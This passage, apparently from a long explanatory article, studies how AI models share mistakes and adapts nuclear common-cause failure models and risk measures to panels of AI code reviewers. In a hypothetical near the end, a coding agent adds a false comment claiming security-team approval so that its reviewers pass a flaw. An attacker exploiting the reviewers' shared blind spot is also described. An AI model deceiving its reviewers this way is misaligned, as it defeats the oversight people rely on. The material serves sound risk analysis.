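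Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from errors in the human ratings. If a person rated an application too low, every model that rated it correctly would seem to have made the same mistake.

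They then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor fits, so the figure doesn't measure wrongful rejection. The share without an interview was somewhat higher when each firm used one of the latest models from five companies, and much higher when all firms used the same model.

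### Judges that favour similar models

Shared mistakes also distort tests in which one model grades another. If the first model in the example graded the second by comparing answers with its own, it would accept both shared mistakes and reject the second model's correct answer to question 6, giving it a score of seven instead of six. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on Helm, where models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

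Goel and colleagues tested a more realistic form of grading, in which a judge model decides whether a written answer is correct without seeing the official solution. They had nine models judge answers from 39 models, and measured each model's similarity to each judge on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. The correlation between similarity and the judge's score averaged 0.84. This is partly because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

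In one case, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The smaller Qwen model actually scored lower on the multiple-choice questions, at 41 percent compared with 51 percent for the Llama model. If the company with two code reviewers used its first reviewer to help choose the second, it could end up with the candidate whose mistakes are most like the first one's.

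### Whether better models share more mistakes

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on two collections of questions, and in all 14 subjects of one of them. It rose more steeply among models trained to follow instructions than among base models. For example, CAPA between the base versions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04, compared with 0.17 between the instruction-trained versions. Similar post-training examples may be the reason, but Goel and colleagues didn't test this.

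The models in both studies are about two years old or older, and it is unclear from more recent studies whether the trend has continued. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how far models' responses to 62 tasks deviated from a standard of fidelity. The deviations of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.12, while those of a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. This is the opposite of the earlier trend, but the result comes from only one pair of strong models, and two models can deviate by the same amount without making the same mistake.

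In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) grouped 15 models by how often they gave the same answers. The four strongest formed a tight cluster, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't show whether strong models share more mistakes, because the comparison includes correct answers. Gemini and Opus were right on 90.5 and 86.9 percent of questions, so they had to agree on at least 77 percent. The two weakest models, each right on about 58 percent, could have agreed on as few as 16 percent.

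### Finding pairs that fail together

Models released in 2026 still share mistakes. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair of models, the researchers compared all five answers from one with all five from the other. The corrected scores averaged roughly 0.14 across the 703 pairs, where zero would mean that two models shared no more mistakes than expected by chance.

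Tieman and Markou also tested whether two models' ordinary writing can predict how often they fail together. They collected 190,000 responses to 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of responses through a file compressor, because two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They then repeated the procedure with scrambled text and adjusted for the result, to remove the effect of which characters a model uses and keep the effect of their order.

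On all ten benchmarks, pairs of models whose writing differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95 percent interval −0.309 to −0.122), after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. The average corrected score was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the fifth of pairs with the least similar. When pairs were compared by similarity in meaning alone, the corresponding scores were nearly the same, at 0.141 and 0.139.

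A buyer could use this method without access to a supplier's weights or training data. But a rank correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in how pairs rank, so the method is a weak guide to any particular pair. The adjustment for scrambled text is essential, because without it, pairs whose writing differed more appeared to share slightly more mistakes. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a panel chosen this way makes fewer errors.

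### Whether the questions are just hard

Eckhardt and Lee's formula implies that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard for all of them. In the example, all five models fail on questions 8, 9 and 10, so the first two models may have nothing in common that the other three lack.

Researchers can adjust for difficulty with item response theory, a method from exam design. It gives each model j an ability and each question i two numbers, one for how easy it is (d_i) and one for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones (a_i):

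chance that model j answers question i correctly = F(a_i × ability_j + d_i)

F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. After estimating these numbers from the models' answers, researchers subtract the predicted chance of a correct answer from the actual result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The residual correlation is the correlation between two models' remainders.

A rough version for the example treats failure on questions 8 to 10 as certain and gives the first two models each a one in seven chance of failing on each of the other questions. The residual correlation between the two models is then −0.17, although their error consistency was 0.58.

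Before the experiment with corrupted inputs, Zinner (2026) made this adjustment in a larger study, *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, which covered 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498, but the median residual correlation was −0.018. Zinner concludes that most joint failures are consistent with shared difficulty. Only about 4 percent of model pairs had answered enough of the same questions to be included. In a second test, ten models answered 1,500 new questions, and a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families (interval 0.039 to 0.093).

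Some shared failures come from the questions. Manrique and colleagues examined what made the ten hardest questions in their test of Colombian law difficult. Two depended on a government resolution that the models had not been given, and one depended on a court ruling issued after the models' training data ended. Another had a faulty answer option, "thirty percent (10%)".

In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. But errors can match even when forecasters reason differently. If two forecasters each give an event a 10 percent chance and it happens, both are off by 90 percentage points. The figures for people also come from earlier research, which may have used questions with fewer surprising outcomes.

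### When an adjustment hides shared errors

This adjustment can mistake shared errors for difficulty because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. Question 8 might be hard, or all five models might have learned the same false claim from the same tutorial. Their answers would be the same either way, and the method would record a hard question. Of the five questions that every model missed in the Colombian test, two had a correct answer such as "both" or "none", and the models tended to pick a concrete alternative. This looks like a shared tendency, but the adjustment would count it as difficulty.

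Jo, Garg and Raghavan tested both the objection and this reply in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). When they accounted for question difficulty in the HELM and Hugging Face answers, the correlations between models became much weaker, and some turned slightly negative. They then estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone. Those models seemed unrelated, although they probably share architecture and training data. Correlations between them appeared as Jo and colleagues added other developers' models. The method had treated questions that OpenAI's models missed together as hard until it included other models that answered them correctly.

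The same thing happened with models whose similarity was known. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, 15 neural networks and two logistic regressions to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The forests looked unrelated to one another when analysed without the other models. Their correlations emerged only as the researchers added the neural networks and regressions, and then 25 artificial models for which every case was equally hard.

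Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement. For example, suppose we define a type of question for each possible combination of right and wrong answers. Five models have 32 combinations, and questions 8 to 10 belong to the type that all five get wrong. A question's type then determines every model's result, so no correlation remains to be explained.

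The usual adjustment is less flexible, but it still pushes the average correlation towards zero. In its simplest form, it sets each question's difficulty so that the predicted number of correct answers equals the actual number, which makes the remainders on each question add up to zero across models. If the remainders of K models have equal variances, the variance formula for pooled losses implies an average correlation of −1/(K − 1), which is −0.003 for 395 models. (Methods that pull extreme difficulty estimates towards the average leave some shared error behind.) This adjustment should therefore produce a median of roughly zero, whatever made the models fail together.

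Zinner's result suggests that a typical pair of models shares few mistakes beyond those that most models make, though Zinner cautions that a small residual correlation doesn't prove independence. The result also can't show how many mistakes nearly all models learned from the same text. Goel and colleagues' check on difficulty has the same weakness, because they defined a hard question as one that few models answered correctly. They found that similarity was about the same for easy and hard questions and slightly higher for the hardest.

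To separate the two explanations, researchers need information beyond the models' answers. They could measure a question's difficulty by how often people answer it correctly, or include models whose training data lacked the suspect text. Experiments that vary the training data, like those of Chang and colleagues, come closer to isolating the cause.

Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the baseline on theoretical grounds and checking whether results hold for several reasonable baselines and a varied set of models. On Hugging Face, they found two clusters of models that differed in their developers and model families more than in the subjects they were good at, and concluded that the models share some errors. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models were nearly independent or all so similar that the method could not detect it.

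### Why hard questions defeat a vote

Shared mistakes affect a vote in the same way whatever their cause. On 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, a vote among all 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5 percent of the time. The models averaged 74.6 percent, and the vote was more accurate than most of them but less accurate than the top four. If the models had failed independently, a majority would have been right on about 98 percent of the questions.

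For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the correct answer, but a vote can't identify which one. If five models answer correctly and the other ten split four, three and three among the wrong options, the correct answer still gets the most votes. If nine of those ten choose the same wrong option, the correct answer loses by nine votes to five. Manrique and colleagues found that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so near-even splits among the wrong options were probably uncommon. They don't report how often models would choose the same wrong option by chance.

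Averaging numerical answers has the same limit. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated. They measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into two parts:

error of one answer = model's average error on the question + remainder

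Suppose the true value is 1,000 and a model's answers scatter around 10,000. Averaging 30 answers removes most of the scatter, but the result is still about ten times the true value. In the experiment, averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced the error by 1.7 percent. If the answers had been independent and centred on the true value, averaging would have reduced the error by 74 to 79 percent.

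Using different models helped only a little. Single answers from two different models had an error correlation of 0.59, which makes 30 different models equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of models, and none did significantly better than a team of copies of the mixture's best model. When copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own for three rounds, disagreement fell by 93 percent. The average error on each question stayed almost unchanged, so agreement after a debate is poor evidence that an answer is right.

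All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, pulling their answers towards about a million. This tendency explained only 17 percent of the variation in a typical model's average errors. The rest could come from similar training text, features of the questions or errors in the answer key, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion weights, so larger ones may do better.

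The remedy depends on the cause of the mistake. If models fail because they lack a document, the company can supply it. If they all learned the same false claim, the company needs a reviewer with other sources, such as a person who knows the subject.

### Rare and costly failures

When every model is wrong, no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can produce a right one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often this happens. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the first two fail independently of each other. If the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three fail together 25 percent of the time. If it is wrong exactly when only one of the first two is wrong, all three never fail together. In both cases every pair of models fails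 independently, so the pairwise correlations are the same.

Chen compared 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 percent. Pairwise measures such as CAPA can therefore make the failure of a whole group look rarer than it is. Because the observed rate is based on only 17 shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. An error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail that problem.

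These tests are too small to measure much rarer failures reliably. If all models fail together on one question in 10,000, a test with 305 questions has a 3 percent chance of including such a question. Even the 12,032 questions on Hugging Face would have only a 70 percent chance of including one, and a single case is not enough to estimate the rate well.

Exam results also give every mistake the same weight. Two code reviewers might share a hundred trivial mistakes and one that exposes every customer's password, and none of the four measures would distinguish the serious mistake from the trivial ones. These tests would also miss a planted trigger or a later unannounced update.

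Models that seem nearly independent on ordinary questions may still fail together when they all receive the same bad input. In a separate experiment, Zinner gave models severely conflicting instructions, which made joint failures 4.3 times as common (interval 3.4 to 5.9). Milder errors in shared evidence had a modest effect on an older group of models and no clear effect on a newer one. The experiment didn't measure how often severe conflicts occur in practice, so an insurer couldn't use it to estimate the chance of a thousand simultaneous claims.

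## Adding common causes to a fault tree

Tests like these measure how often models make the same mistake, but not how often a shared mistake leads to an accident, which also depends on what else has to go wrong. Engineers work that out with a fault tree, a diagram they build backwards from an outcome they want to avoid, called the top event. They ask which failures could cause the top event, then what could cause each of those, and stop at events whose probabilities they can estimate, called basic events.

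### From a flaw to a release

For the software company, the top event is that a flawed change reaches customers. Suppose an AI agent now writes the code and two AI reviewers check its changes. A flawed change ships only if the agent writes a flaw and the change gets past review. An AND gate joins these two events, since both must happen. A change can get past review because both reviewers miss the flaw, or because an engineer skips the review to ship an urgent fix. An OR gate joins these events, since either is enough.

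Two combinations of basic events can therefore cause the top event:

- The agent writes a flaw, the first reviewer misses it, and the second reviewer misses it.
- The agent writes a flaw, and an engineer skips the review.

Each combination is a minimal cut set, meaning that it causes the top event but would no longer do so if any one of its failures were absent. (He and Yu's cut for a vote among agents is the size of the smallest such set.)

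An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of independent events. An OR gate adds them and subtracts the chance that both happen, which is negligible when both are rare. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 changes a year and 2 percent of them, or 200, contain a flaw. The two reviewers are better than the earlier pair, and each misses 1 percent of flaws. Engineers skip the review for one change in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both reviewers miss a flaw with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Adding the 0.0001 chance that the review is skipped gives a probability of 0.0002 that a flaw gets past review. The company would then ship one flawed change every 25 years on average.

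Multiplying the two miss rates is wrong if the reviewers share a cause of failure. Take a beta factor of 0.1, the share that Jones considers typical of engineered systems. The analyst then replaces "the first reviewer misses" with an OR gate over two basic events, a miss of the reviewer's own (0.009) and a shared miss (0.001). The same shared event also goes under the second reviewer. If A and B are the separate misses and C is the shared one, both reviewers miss when

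(A or C) and (B or C) = (A and B) or C

C alone makes both reviewers miss the flaw, so C and the flaw form a new, smaller cut set. The probability that both reviewers miss a flaw is now 0.009 × 0.009 + 0.001, or about 0.00108, nearly eleven times the first answer.

| How a flaw gets past review | Misses treated as independent | Common cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer misses it separately | 0.0001 | 0.00008 |
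| Both miss it through a shared cause | – | 0.001 |
| An engineer skips the review | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Total | 0.0002 | 0.00118 |

The company should now expect to ship a flawed change about every four years. Its priorities also change, because stopping engineers from skipping reviews would halve the risk in the first tree but remove only about 8 percent of it in the second. Adding a third reviewer with the same shared cause would cut the chance that all of them miss a flaw only from 0.00108 to 0.0010007, whereas in the first tree it would make such a miss 100 times less likely.

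### One shared fraction or several

The calculation above uses the beta-factor model, which needs only a component's total failure rate and its beta factor. The company could estimate both by planting 10,000 known flaws. It should see about 11 joint misses, compared with one if the reviewers were independent. A count of 11 typically varies by about three by chance, so the estimated beta factor would probably fall between 0.07 and 0.13.

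With three or more reviewers, the model leaves something out. It assumes that a shared cause strikes all of them or none, but two reviewers might learn from a tutorial that the third never saw. The basic parameter model allows for this. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, set it out for failures over time, and it works in much the same way for misses per flaw. Q1 is the probability of a cause that makes one particular reviewer miss alone, Q2 that of a cause that strikes one particular pair, and Q3 that of a cause that strikes all three. Each reviewer belongs to two pairs, so its total miss rate is

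Qt = Q1 + 2Q2 + Q3

If Q1 is 0.009, Q2 is 0.0003 and Q3 is 0.0004, each reviewer still misses 1 percent of flaws, and a tenth of those misses still come from shared causes. But the probability that all three miss the same flaw is now only about 0.0004, because some shared causes affect just two reviewers. The beta-factor model is therefore too pessimistic in this case. It is too optimistic if the company ships any change that two of the three reviewers approve. A flaw then gets through when at least two reviewers miss it. The probability of that is about 0.0015, but the beta-factor model gives 0.0012.

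The basic parameter model requires a separate estimate for every size of joint failure. Troffaes and colleagues point out that the data for these estimates are usually sparse, because failures of more than two components are rare. Failure records for individual components are much more plentiful, but they often don't show what else failed at the time.

The alpha-factor model uses both kinds of record. It takes the total failure rate Qt from the large collection and the pattern of joint failures from the small one. The alpha factor αj is the fraction of failure events that involve exactly j components. In the example, out of every 1,000 events about 954 involve one reviewer, 32 involve two and 14 involve all three, so α1 is 0.954, α2 is 0.032 and α3 is 0.014. The analyst can recover the basic parameters from these fractions:

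Q2 = α2 × Qt / (α1 + 2α2 + 3α3)

Q3 = 3α3 × Qt / (α1 + 2α2 + 3α3)

The sum in the denominator is the average number of reviewers that fail per event, which is 1.06 here. With Qt at 0.01, the formulas give back 0.0003 and 0.0004.

Troffaes and colleagues note that machines that fail independently never fail at exactly the same instant. Two reviewers, however, can independently miss the same flaw, so the analyst has to subtract these coincidences before calculating the alpha factors. In the example, they make up about a fifth of the flaws that exactly two reviewers miss.

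### What the nuclear records show

American nuclear engineers mostly use the alpha-factor model or a close relative, both described in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guides NUREG/CR-4780 and NUREG/CR-5485. The models' figures come from a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the commission. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that alpha factors vary widely between types of equipment. The starting estimates, made before considering a particular component's records, are 20 to 100 percent above the general figure for valves and 40 to 70 percent below it for pumps and generators. Estimates for strainers, which filter debris out of water, are two to three times the general figure, presumably because the same dirty water can clog all of them.

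The alpha factor also depends on the cause of failure. In one category of motor-driven pumps, about 1.1 percent of failure events in groups of two involve both pumps, compared with 3.5 percent of events with an environmental cause. The overall alpha factor is the average of the alpha factors for each cause, weighted by how often that cause occurs.

The same distinction would be useful for the code reviewers. Suppose 90 percent of missed flaws are random lapses, 1 percent of which affect both reviewers, and the other 10 percent come from misleading documents, which affect both reviewers half the time. Then about 6 percent of missed flaws get past both. But once the company learns that a misleading document caused the first reviewer's miss, it should estimate a 50 percent chance that the second reviewer missed the flaw too. The NRC makes a similar adjustment when it assesses a deficiency at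 a power station. If the deficiency could have affected every redundant component in a group, the NRC changes the probability of a common-cause failure accordingly, and this often contributes much of the deficiency's estimated risk.

### Grouping and scoring

Before estimating any of these numbers, the analyst must decide which components might fail together. The NRC defines a common cause component group as a set of components, usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, with a high potential for failing together. The feature they share is called the coupling factor. Choosing the groups depends partly on judgement, and the NRC warns that modelling uncertainties can exaggerate the risk of common-cause failure enough to affect decisions.

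A component can belong to several groups. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, developed a method for such cases at Idaho National Laboratory and tried it on a digital reactor shutdown system. The system has eight processors that send shutdown signals, two in each of four separate divisions. All eight have the same function, hardware, software and manufacturer, so they form one group. The two in each division also share a location and may receive different inputs than the pairs in other divisions do, so each pair forms its own group.

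Every group gets its own beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that strike that group. A component's independent failures are whatever remains:

independent part = (1 − sum of its group betas) × Qt

In ordinary models, each component belongs to one common-cause group. Putting a component in several groups can result in the same failure being counted twice. The formula avoids this by dividing a single total.

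There were no records from which to calculate the group betas, so Bao and colleagues scored them with a questionnaire. They adapted a method that R. A. Humphreys developed with the engineering company Rolls-Royce and Associates for hardware. The analyst grades eight defences against common-cause failure from A (worst) to E (best), looks up the points for each grade, and divides the total by a constant. For software, Bao and colleagues changed the points to put more weight on diversity and human error, and widened the possible range of beta to run from 0.001 to 0.999. Humphreys's version for hardware goes no higher than 0.3. The group of all eight processors received these scores for software:

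| Defence | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | A | 23,976 |
| Separation | A+ | 10,112 |
| Understanding | A | 7,992 |
| Analysis | D | 45 |
| Human–machine interface | C | 379 |
| Safety culture | E | 7 |
| Control | D | 28 |
| Tests | C | 379 |
| Total | | 42,918 |

Dividing by 100,000 gives a group beta of 0.429. The pairs in each division have a group beta of 0.568, the table's value if the separation grade falls from A+ to A. Each processor belongs to one group of each kind, so its software betas add up to 0.997, and 0.3 percent of its software failures are independent. For hardware, the two betas are 0.045 and 0.123, so about 83 percent of failures are independent.

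Despite these high betas, shared software failures contributed little to the system's risk. The calculated probability that the system fails to shut down the reactor is 1.27 in a million, and more than 95 percent of it comes from a mechanical common-cause failure of the control rods. Bao and colleagues credit the redundancy of the design and the reliability of its digital parts. When parts rarely fail, shared failures can add little risk even if they make up a large fraction of all failures.

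The scores are much less certain than their three decimal places suggest. Bao and colleagues call their changes to the points a preliminary solution. Three of the eight grades account for 98 percent of the total, so a single judgement can change the answer considerably. If the company used this table for its two code reviewers and gave the other seven defences the grades above, the estimated share of flaws that both miss would be 0.43 percent with a diversity grade of A and 0.20 percent with a C. It isn't obvious which grade two models from different developers should get if they learned from much of the same web text. The scoring also treats each group separately, so the betas of a component in several groups can add up to more than 1, which would make the independent part negative.

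### Four shared causes among the reviewers

Suppose the company has added a third reviewer and looked for coupling factors. All three models learned from overlapping web text. The first and second are built on the same base model. The first and third look up known vulnerabilities in the same database, so they form what He and Yu call an epistemic fault domain. The second and third run on the same cloud provider.

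The cloud provider needs different treatment from the other three. Ma and colleagues distinguish failures of redundant digital components from a single digital failure that disables several things that depend on it. They recommend modeling the second kind of dependency explicitly. In the company's tree, a cloud outage is therefore a separate basic event. An outage lets flaws through only if the release system treats a missing verdict as approval, so the tree also shows that the company could remove this cause by changing one setting.

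The figures below are invented. Each reviewer misses 1 percent of flaws, and an outage that counts as approval occurs 0.02 percent of the time.

| Shared cause | Reviewers affected | Group beta | Probability per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | All three | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Base model | First and second | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Vulnerability database | First and third | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Cloud provider | Second and third | Separate event | 0.0002 |

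The probability that all three reviewers miss a flaw is about 0.00042. The web text has the smallest beta, but it accounts for 96 percent of this probability because it is the only cause that affects all three. Every other route to that outcome requires at least two things to go wrong.

A company that can afford only two reviewers can also use the grouping to choose which two. The reviewers have identical individual miss rates, but the probability that both miss a flaw is 0.0015 for the first and second, 0.0010 for the first and third, and 0.0007 for the second and third.

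### Whether the method carries over to AI

Fault trees are one tool of probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and severity of accidents by tracing the paths that lead to them. The method gained prominence in the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear power and chemical manufacturing. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for general-purpose AI and argues that fault trees can be inadequate there. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts in this way.

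That objection is only a minor problem for the company's tree, which treats each model as a single component and uses its measured miss rate. It would be a much more serious problem for a tree built to explain why a model misses a flaw.

It is harder to answer their objection that a fault tree contains only the failures somebody thought of, while an AI system can find new ones. For example, the coding agent might add a comment saying the security team has already approved the way a change stores passwords, and both reviewers might believe it. The tree has no event for this, so the calculated risk doesn't include it. The analyst can add the event after someone notices it, but by then the agent may have found another way past the reviewers. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore start from a broad list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and look for hazards connected with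 each, so that assessors depend less on the dangers people already discuss.

The beta factor also changes with the inputs. Suppose the company tests its two original reviewers on a set of flaws, one in a thousand of which is the insecure password storage from the tutorial. Both reviewers always miss it, which produces the shared miss rate of 0.001. But the agent that writes the code learned from the same tutorial, and one in a hundred of its flaws is insecure password storage. On its code, each reviewer misses 1.9 percent of flaws, the beta factor is 0.53, and both reviewers miss about 1 percent. The company ships two flawed changes a year instead of one every four or five years, although neither reviewer has changed. The fault tree underestimated this rate because it treated writing a flaw and failing to catch it as independent events.

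An attacker who discovers the reviewers' shared blind spot and contributes code to the company's product will submit only changes that exploit it. Both reviewers will miss nearly all of these changes, so the miss rate and the beta factor approach 1. Pumps can also share a design defect, but the defect doesn't become more common when somebody notices it. The analyst therefore needs a separate branch of the fault tree for deliberate attacks, with its own probabilities.

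*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) reports that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on one another, which is the error in the company's first tree. The paper recommends that analysts lay out the causal steps from hazard to harm before estimating any probabilities, so that the links between steps are visible. It also found that all five industries it surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. Developers can't yet give many such guarantees for AI, because they don't write a model's internal logic by hand and can't fully inspect it.

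Because precise probabilities can't be estimated for novel events, Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. The company might say only that the chance of a shared miss is between 0.001 and 0.01 per flaw. With 200 flaws a year, it would expect shared misses to let through between one flaw every five years and two a year. This range is too wide to show whether a third reviewer is worth paying for, but it rules out the one joint miss in fifty years that multiplication gives.

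### Estimating from few records

Even the nuclear industry is running short of data. According to Ma and colleagues, American reactors had an average of 32.8 common-cause events a year from 1997 to 2001 but only 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020. Events in which a whole group failed completely fell from five a year to one every two years. The decline is good for safety but makes the alpha factors harder to estimate. The laboratory's study of how to estimate them for digital control systems was still under way in July 2026.

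Analysts with few records usually rely on Bayesian statistics, which combines the data with a prior, a statement of what they believed beforehand. For the alpha factors, the result is a weighted average:

estimate of αj = (nj + s × tj) / (N + s)

Here nj is the number of recorded events in which exactly j components failed, N is the total number of events, and tj is the analyst's prior estimate. The prior gets as much weight as s recorded events.

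The choice of prior can matter more than the data. Troffaes and colleagues give an example with four redundant components and 36 failure events, of which 35 involved one component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. One analyst expects 0.5 percent of events to involve all four components and gives this opinion a weight of 10, so she estimates that share as 0.05/46, or about 0.1 percent. Another analyst considers all four sizes of failure equally likely and uses a weight of 4, which gives 1/40, or 2.5 percent.

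If these were the records of four code reviewers that each miss 1 percent of flaws, the first analyst would conclude that roughly one flaw in 24,000 gets past all four, and the second that one in 1,200 does. At 200 flaws a year, a flaw would ship about once every 120 years by the first estimate and once every six years by the second. Troffaes and colleagues call the variation between priors "somewhat alarming".

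Their remedy is to use a set of priors and report the lowest and highest results. Suppose the analyst will say only that between 0.5 and 5 percent of events involve all four reviewers, and lets s range from 1 to 10, the values that Troffaes and colleagues find reasonable. Among flaws that at least one reviewer misses, the estimated share that all four miss then runs from 0.005/37, or one in 7,400, to 0.5/46, or one in 92. A company that can't tolerate the higher figure needs more evidence, and a single estimate in the middle would have hidden that.

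More records narrow the range of estimates. With 360 events and still no failure of all four reviewers, the highest estimate falls from one in 92 to one in 740. A power station might wait decades for that many pump failures, but the software company could record 360 events in perhaps a few days by planting fewer than 10,000 flaws in test code. This is the main way the method suits AI better than nuclear equipment.

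The test results hold only for the kinds of flaw the company planted and the model versions it tested. After a supplier's update, the analyst can give the old counts less weight by lowering N, which widens the range again. But no priors over the alpha factors can correct for an event missing from the tree. If the company can't justify even a range for the shared misses, it has to use bounds that need no estimate of correlation.

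## Risk measures for failures that come together

An insurer that knows how often AI systems fail, alone and together, still has to turn those figures into a score it can compare with a limit. A rule for doing this is called a risk measure, and a poorly chosen one can make the risk of shared failures look low.

Suppose the insurer covers two chatbots, each with a 4 percent chance per year of a failure that costs 100 units. The 95 percent value at risk is the smallest amount that covers the year's loss in at least 95 percent of years. If the chatbots fail independently, at least one fails in 7.84 percent of years, so value at risk is 100. If they run on one model and always fail together, 96 percent of years have no loss, so value at risk is 0. The shared model looks safer by this measure, although it makes a loss of 200 in one year 25 times as likely.

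Expected shortfall correctly ranks the chatbots as riskier when they fail together. If they fail independently, the worst 5 percent of years consist of 0.16 percentage points in which both fail and 4.84 in which one does, for an average loss of 103.2. If they fail together, the worst 5 percent consist of 4 percentage points with a loss of 200 and 1 with no loss, for an average loss of 160.

| | Fail independently | Always fail together |
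|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 8 | 8 |
| Value at risk, 95 percent | 100 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5 percent | 103.2 | 160 |

Value at risk would also rank the pairs correctly at the 97 percent level, with 100 for the independent pair and 200 for the other. But at any level it ignores the size of losses beyond its cut-off. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, a customer-service agent occasionally makes an irreversible transfer of around $80,000, and the company accepts a risk of $2,500 per session at the 99 percent level. With enough safeguards, value at risk falls below that limit, but expected shortfall never does. Even at its best, human review lets through one such transfer in about 1,500 sessions, which alone puts expected shortfall at roughly $5,300. The inputs are illustrative, but any loss that is rare and large enough would have the same effect.

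### Coherent and convex measures

Let R(X) be the score of an uncertain loss X. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure should have. Two of them are simple. A loss that is at least as large in every case must score at least as high, and adding a fixed amount to every outcome must add that amount to the score. The other two are

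subadditivity: R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y)

positive homogeneity: R(cX) = c × R(X) for any c ≥ 0

Subadditivity means that the score for two risks held together is never more than the sum of their separate scores. Value at risk is not subadditive, since each chatbot scores 0 on its own but the independent pair scores 100. Positive homogeneity means that doubling every loss doubles the score. A measure with all four properties is called coherent.

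Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, argued that risk can grow faster than the size of a position. An investor with a very large holding, for example, may struggle to sell it. They therefore replaced subadditivity and positive homogeneity with a single weaker condition:

convexity: R(wX + (1 − w)Y) ≤ w × R(X) + (1 − w) × R(Y) for any w between 0 and 1

In other words, splitting work between two systems never scores worse than the weighted average of giving all of it to one or the other. Value at risk fails this test too. If a shop splits its requests evenly between the two independent chatbots, its value at risk is 50, but if it gives them all to one chatbot, its value at risk is 0.

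Every coherent measure is convex, but a convex measure need not be coherent. Coherence implies convexity because, by subadditivity, the risk of a mixture is at most the sum of the risks of its two weighted parts, and by positive homogeneity, the weights w and 1 − w factor out of those risks.

### Why failing together earns no credit

Expected shortfall is coherent, and the reason it is subadditive also explains when pooling doesn't help. The pair's score is its average loss in its worst 5 percent of years. Over those years, neither chatbot's average loss can exceed the average for its own worst 5 percent, which is 80, so the pair's score can't exceed 160.

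If the chatbots fail independently, only one of them fails in most of the pair's worst years. Each chatbot's average loss across all of the pair's worst years is therefore 51.6, well below its own score of 80. If they always fail together, the pair's worst years are also each chatbot's worst years, so the two scores of 80 add up to 160.

Two losses don't have to be equal for their expected shortfalls to add up exactly. Tsanakas (2009), in *To split or not to split*, calls two losses comonotonic if both are increasing functions of the same random quantity. For example, an outage might cost one company $10 a minute and another $1,000 a minute. If its length determines both losses, they are comonotonic, and the expected shortfall of the combined loss equals the sum of the two companies' expected shortfalls.

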